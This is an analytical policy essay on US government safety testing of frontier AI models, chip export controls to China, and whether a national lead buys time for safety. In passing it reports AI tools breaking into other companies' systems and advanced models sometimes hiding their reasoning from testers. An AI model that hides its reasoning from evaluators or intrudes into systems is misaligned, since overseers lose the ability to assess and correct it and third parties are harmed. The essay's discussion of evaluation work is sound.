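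Officials settled the details in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). By 10 September the White House had still not published the scheme (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). There are good reasons to keep a test of hacking ability secret, since publishing it could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. But a secret test cannot do much for public trust, because a hospital in Brazil, for example, will not choose an American model for passing a test that nobody outside the US government can describe.

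The institute did publish some work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions that the institute developed with Scale AI, which then tested about 30 frontier models on them. The models got about half right, and the best got 67%. They usually answered even when they identified a potential for misuse, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. This gave the institute a public measure of a chemical danger two years after Biden had asked it to look for such dangers.

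Kelly's defence of voluntary testing has some support. Two leading companies signed agreements within a year of the institute's founding, at a time when a regulator would have had to write rules without good tests to base them on. But *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the British institute, which is not a regulator either, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Companies may cooperate more readily with a body that cannot punish them, but that body also has no way to make them submit a model for testing.

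Even with compulsory access, testers could still miss a serious danger in a model they examine. NIST called its results for Sonnet preliminary and acknowledged that more time and resources could have broadened the findings. Kimi K3's overall hacking score was based on a single set of 41 tasks, which made it less certain than other models' scores. More time would help less with a model that hides its reasoning, as Mills's sources said the most advanced ones sometimes do. Because the institute now concentrates on risks it can demonstrate, it may be slow to look for a danger that no model has yet shown.

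### Did testing give the United States an advantage?

The best evidence for testing is that it gives early warning. Defenders learned from the assessment of Kimi K3 what to expect from the model shortly before anyone could download it. In April 2026, British testers found that two American models showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability they had ever seen. Britain's cyber security agency then issued international warnings. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026) reports that the British institute regards the period before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare.

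Measuring what government testing added would require comparing it with what the companies' own testers and private security firms would have found and made public. The American institute's share is even harder to isolate because the British institute was testing Claude before it. The American institute's most distinctive contribution was probably the help of agencies such as the National Security Agency. A warning about hacking protects Chinese networks as well as American ones if people in both countries can read it.

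There is also some evidence that testing made models harder to attack. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the renamed institute had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which together could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and that OpenAI fixed them within one working day. How much the institute's testing helped depends on how long the flaws would have lasted if only OpenAI had been looking. The published tests of Sonnet and o1 measured what the models could do and whether their safeguards held, not how well the companies protected the weights from theft, so they don't support the claim that testing kept China from getting American technology.

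The evidence for faster government use of AI is an agreement, not a result. In 2026 NIST announced that the institute would help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI for a government platform called USAi. This could spare agencies from repeating each other's tests. Comparing approval times before and after the agreement would show whether it did.

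Influence over foreign standards is the hardest benefit to judge. The Biden administration consulted twenty countries about the 2023 commitments, and Kelly later noted that a code of conduct agreed by the G7 group of rich democracies closely resembled them. The institute also helped found an international network that had ten members by November 2024. That autumn the institute ran a trial with its British and Singaporean counterparts on Meta's Llama 3.1, using well-known tests of mathematics, reading and languages. NIST said the purpose was to learn how to test together, not to discover anything new about the model.

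Common methods would save American companies from satisfying a different test in every country, which was one of Kelly's aims. Other countries might have chosen similar methods without the Americans, since Britain had set up its own institute and the European Union had written its own law. American methods would also not necessarily favour American products, because a government could adopt them in full and use them to pick the best Chinese model it could afford.

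## Chip export controls and the argument that a lead buys time for safety

On 16 September 2022 Sullivan said American export controls now had to aim for the country to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He said officials had long used a "sliding scale" approach, which aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors.

Sullivan meant a lead in the chips themselves. In the text published by the White House, AI is one item in a list of computing technologies, and he did not discuss its safety. As an example of what controls could do, he cited Russia, whose forces he said had resorted to using dishwasher chips in military equipment.

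In *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, Wolf, a lawyer who had worked at the government's export control bureau, told Schneider and Zhang (2022) what was new about this approach. Since the Cold War, governments had mostly controlled goods with an identifiable link to a weapon. Sullivan wanted to restrict products whose main uses were commercial, because modern militaries also depend on them.

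### How the first rule worked

The bureau issued its rule three weeks later. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a company needed a licence to sell China any chip that met two thresholds at once:

- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more;
- it had a processing score of 4,800 or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800.

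Officials would normally refuse the licence. Both thresholds matter for AI because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that must constantly pass results to each other.

The rule also aimed to stop China from making such chips itself. According to CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, it cut Chinese factories off from American equipment for making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres and below, and advanced memory chips. American engineers could not help those factories, even with tools that were not subject to export controls. Foreign companies that used American technology to make the restricted chips needed a licence too.

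Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, only had to get below one of the two thresholds. It slowed the connections between chips and left the processing power alone:

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Position in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | needed a licence from October 2022 |
| A800 | about 5,000 | 400 | legal until the 2023 rule |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | legal until the 2023 rule |
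| H20 | about 2,400 | 900 | built to comply with the 2023 rule |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | eligible for a licence from January 2026 |

For several months, Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, which had three times the processing power of the A100, a chip the US government had just barred them from buying.

### How the rules changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap. It dropped the transfer rate and instead used the processing score and performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that, given another chance, the administration would have used that measure in 2022. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored only half the old threshold but had very fast memory, so it was still good at running models that were already trained.

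In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips rely on, to the export controls. Buchanan wished he had acted on both sooner. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued days before Biden left office, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies. It also put the weights of some closed models under export control for the first time.

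Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce this last rule, but they kept most of the earlier ones. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences under the 2023 rule.

The Trump administration first tightened and then loosened limits on chip sales to China. It restricted the H20 in April 2025, then allowed sales again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the much more powerful H200 eligible for case-by-case approval. Exporters had to show that American customers would not face shortages, and shipments to China could not exceed half of those to the United States.

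In July a commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had arrived in China, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October and stopped shipping them without explaining why.

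The government tightened the rules again that November. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which let them train models without importing the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk of smuggling. It formally abolished most of Biden's last rule, including the control on model weights.

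### Were the controls a safety policy?

The bureau's reasons for the controls in 2022 were mainly military. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons and speed up military decisions, and using AI to monitor its citizens. It did not mention AI accidents or models that escape human control. Buchanan, who disclosed that he now does some advising for Anthropic, told ChinaTalk that officials had justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons and code-breaking. He thought the controls made sense whether or not very powerful AI was ever built.

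Section 3(a) of the memorandum, signed two years after the 2022 chip controls, describes a different benefit of American leadership, which is that it helps like-minded countries limit misuse and accidents together. The administration therefore adopted the controls before it had this argument for them. The controls could still have made AI safer, but officials had not designed them to. A policy meant to buy time for safety would presumably have placed some requirements on the American laboratories that gained the time, and the 2022 rules placed none on them.

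The January 2025 rule came closer to tying exports to safety. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it offered the best American models and chips to buyers who accepted "safety and security mitigations". These conditions applied mainly to computing facilities and customers abroad, and the government never enforced them. Trump's January 2026 rule requires independent testing, but the laboratory tests the chips' speed.

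The stated purpose of the controls has also changed. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, told Sullivan in 2025 that their defenders had first wanted to deny China military applications, then to deny it frontier models, and finally just to run ten times as many AI "workers" as China could. Sullivan called his own reasoning common sense, saying that chips help to build a military advantage, so a country should not give them to a serious competitor. By November 2026 the government was openly targeting China's frontier models. The new rule, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is meant to make it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips "to train advanced SI models", SI being the Trump administration's abbreviation for superintelligence.

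### How far ahead the United States is

In October 2026 Sullivan estimated that the best American models were about six months ahead, and credited the lead largely to chips. Bajraktari, speaking beside him, called the race increasingly "neck and neck". In early 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that compares models across many benchmarks, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The American institute's assessment of GLM-5.2 suggested a gap of about four months in hacking.

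All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. The gap between the best unreleased models could be larger, since American companies are holding some back, though Chinese companies may be doing the same.

A six-month gap seems modest after four years of controls, but nobody knows how small it would have been without them. Leaks partly explain why it isn't larger. According to The Harvard Crimson, Sullivan said that China makes only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40%. If that is even roughly right, most of China's advanced computing power comes from chips that the controls were supposed to keep from it, and better enforcement would do more than another threshold. Buchanan said the best argument against the policy, which he never heard at the time, was that the government could not enforce it. He did not accept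 that argument, but he said there were "real questions on enforcement" and that he would have liked to strengthen it.

The controls may also shrink the US lead later. Peter Wennink, then head of the Dutch equipment maker ASML, predicted in 2021 that China, if cut off, would learn to make everything itself within 15 years. Tudor Brown, a former director of China's leading chipmaker, expected a delay of two to five years, according to CSIS. If they are right, the controls widen the gap now but may narrow it in the 2030s. That trade-off is worthwhile if the most dangerous models arrive soon, but not if they take decades.

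### Two laboratories and one lead

Buchanan said that a lead only buys time, which does no good if the country wastes it. Suppose the best US models are six months ahead of China's, and US companies spend two of those months on extra testing. They still release their next models four months before China can match them, and they have used part of the lead for safety, which is how the argument is supposed to work.

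The difficulty with this argument is that companies, not countries, train frontier models, and the two leading companies are almost level. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's capabilities index in November 2026. Eight days after its release, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model roughly tied it. The best score on the index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a company that paused for two months would lose a little over two points.

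If Anthropic paused alone, OpenAI would take first place, and the United States would still be six months ahead of China because OpenAI had kept going. Only Anthropic would lose customers and investors. OpenAI would face the same losses if it paused alone, so each company has a reason to wait for the other to go first. Widening the lead over China from six months to twelve would not change that.

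A law or an agreement between them could make both companies pause. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed an agreement on 30 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want laboratories to set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

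Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a perplexity limit would push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. A company could stay under the limit by using this method to make its model far more capable without improving its prediction of text.

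Kaplan objected to the measure more than to the idea of limits. Other developers close behind would also have to accept limits. If they did, the lead over China would finally become useful for safety, because the developers could use it to estimate roughly how long they could hold back before a Chinese company passed them. To hold back longer, they would need China's agreement too.

### Does seeking a lead make the race more dangerous?

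Labenz raised the main objection with Sullivan in 2025. He argued that Chinese leaders hear Americans call chips the new oil and see the United States cutting China off from them, as it cut Japan off from oil before Pearl Harbor. He feared that the two countries would "race to defend [themselves] against one another", and could not picture a stable end to it.

Sullivan answered that people who say this also tend to say the controls do not work, and that the two claims conflict. He said China largely believed it would soon make good chips of its own, and that he had seen no sign that it had decided on war. His answer is fair about war but weaker about safety, because a government that thinks it can catch up has a strong reason to hurry.

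*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, examines when hurrying becomes dangerous, using a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no risk). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

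A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins safely, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader has a safety level of *s* and a capability lead of *d* over the second team. To overtake, the second team must cut its safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is also its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is the better choice whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1.

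This supports the usual defence of the controls, that a narrow lead is more dangerous than a wide one. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Doubling the lead reduces it to 20%. But if the effort to double the lead also raises enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster returns to 60%. Labenz and Sullivan can therefore both be partly right. Whether the controls reduce the risk depends on whether they widen the lead faster than they raise enmity, and nobody has measured their effect on enmity.

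The formula also depends on the gap to the nearest rival, whatever country that rival is in. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the nearest rival is American, and the gap is close to zero. Both companies can still be careful if neither much minds the other winning, or if they agree on binding limits.

The model is crude, and it fits a race to build a dangerous system better than commercial competition to sell useful AI. It has a single winner and a single disaster, and it assumes that safety always slows development. Sullivan rejected that assumption when he argued that trusted AI is adopted sooner.

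### Controls and talks

Biden's officials tried to reduce the hostility by talking to China while restricting its access to chips. In November 2023, a month after the second chip rule, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

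Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. About two weeks later the administration announced its December chip rule, and the next day China banned exports to the United States of several minerals used in making chips. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that he had paired intense competition with intense diplomacy "to good effect". The Lima statement is his best evidence, but it addressed a danger that both governments already feared and did not require either to slow its AI development.

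Under Trump, the controls became open to bargaining. After meeting Xi in 2025, he said he would allow H200 sales, though Reuters also mentions months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. That November, the government began a one-year suspension of a new rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms (Federal Register, 2025). Trump and Xi met again in September 2026, and two months later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to chips.

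Export controls and talks with China can coexist, since neither has ended the other. It is less clear whether they help each other. A government could allow more chip sales to China in exchange for safety commitments, but it would give up some of its lead. It can also make each concession only once, so if it trades chip sales for soybean purchases or minerals, it has less left to offer for safety.

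Sullivan said at Harvard in October 2026, a few weeks after the summit, that he did not think China was ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier" but expected the two countries would have to negotiate eventually. He also said "the most important race of them all" might be avoiding a race to the bottom, in which each side is so intent on winning that neither takes the steps needed to make AI do more good than harm.

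This changes his priorities more than his policy. He still valued the American lead in the best models and credited it to chips, and nothing in his reported remarks suggests that he wanted to lift the controls. But in 2022 he set no limit on "as large of a lead as possible" and named no risk that would justify accepting a smaller one, whereas by 2026 he had named such a risk.
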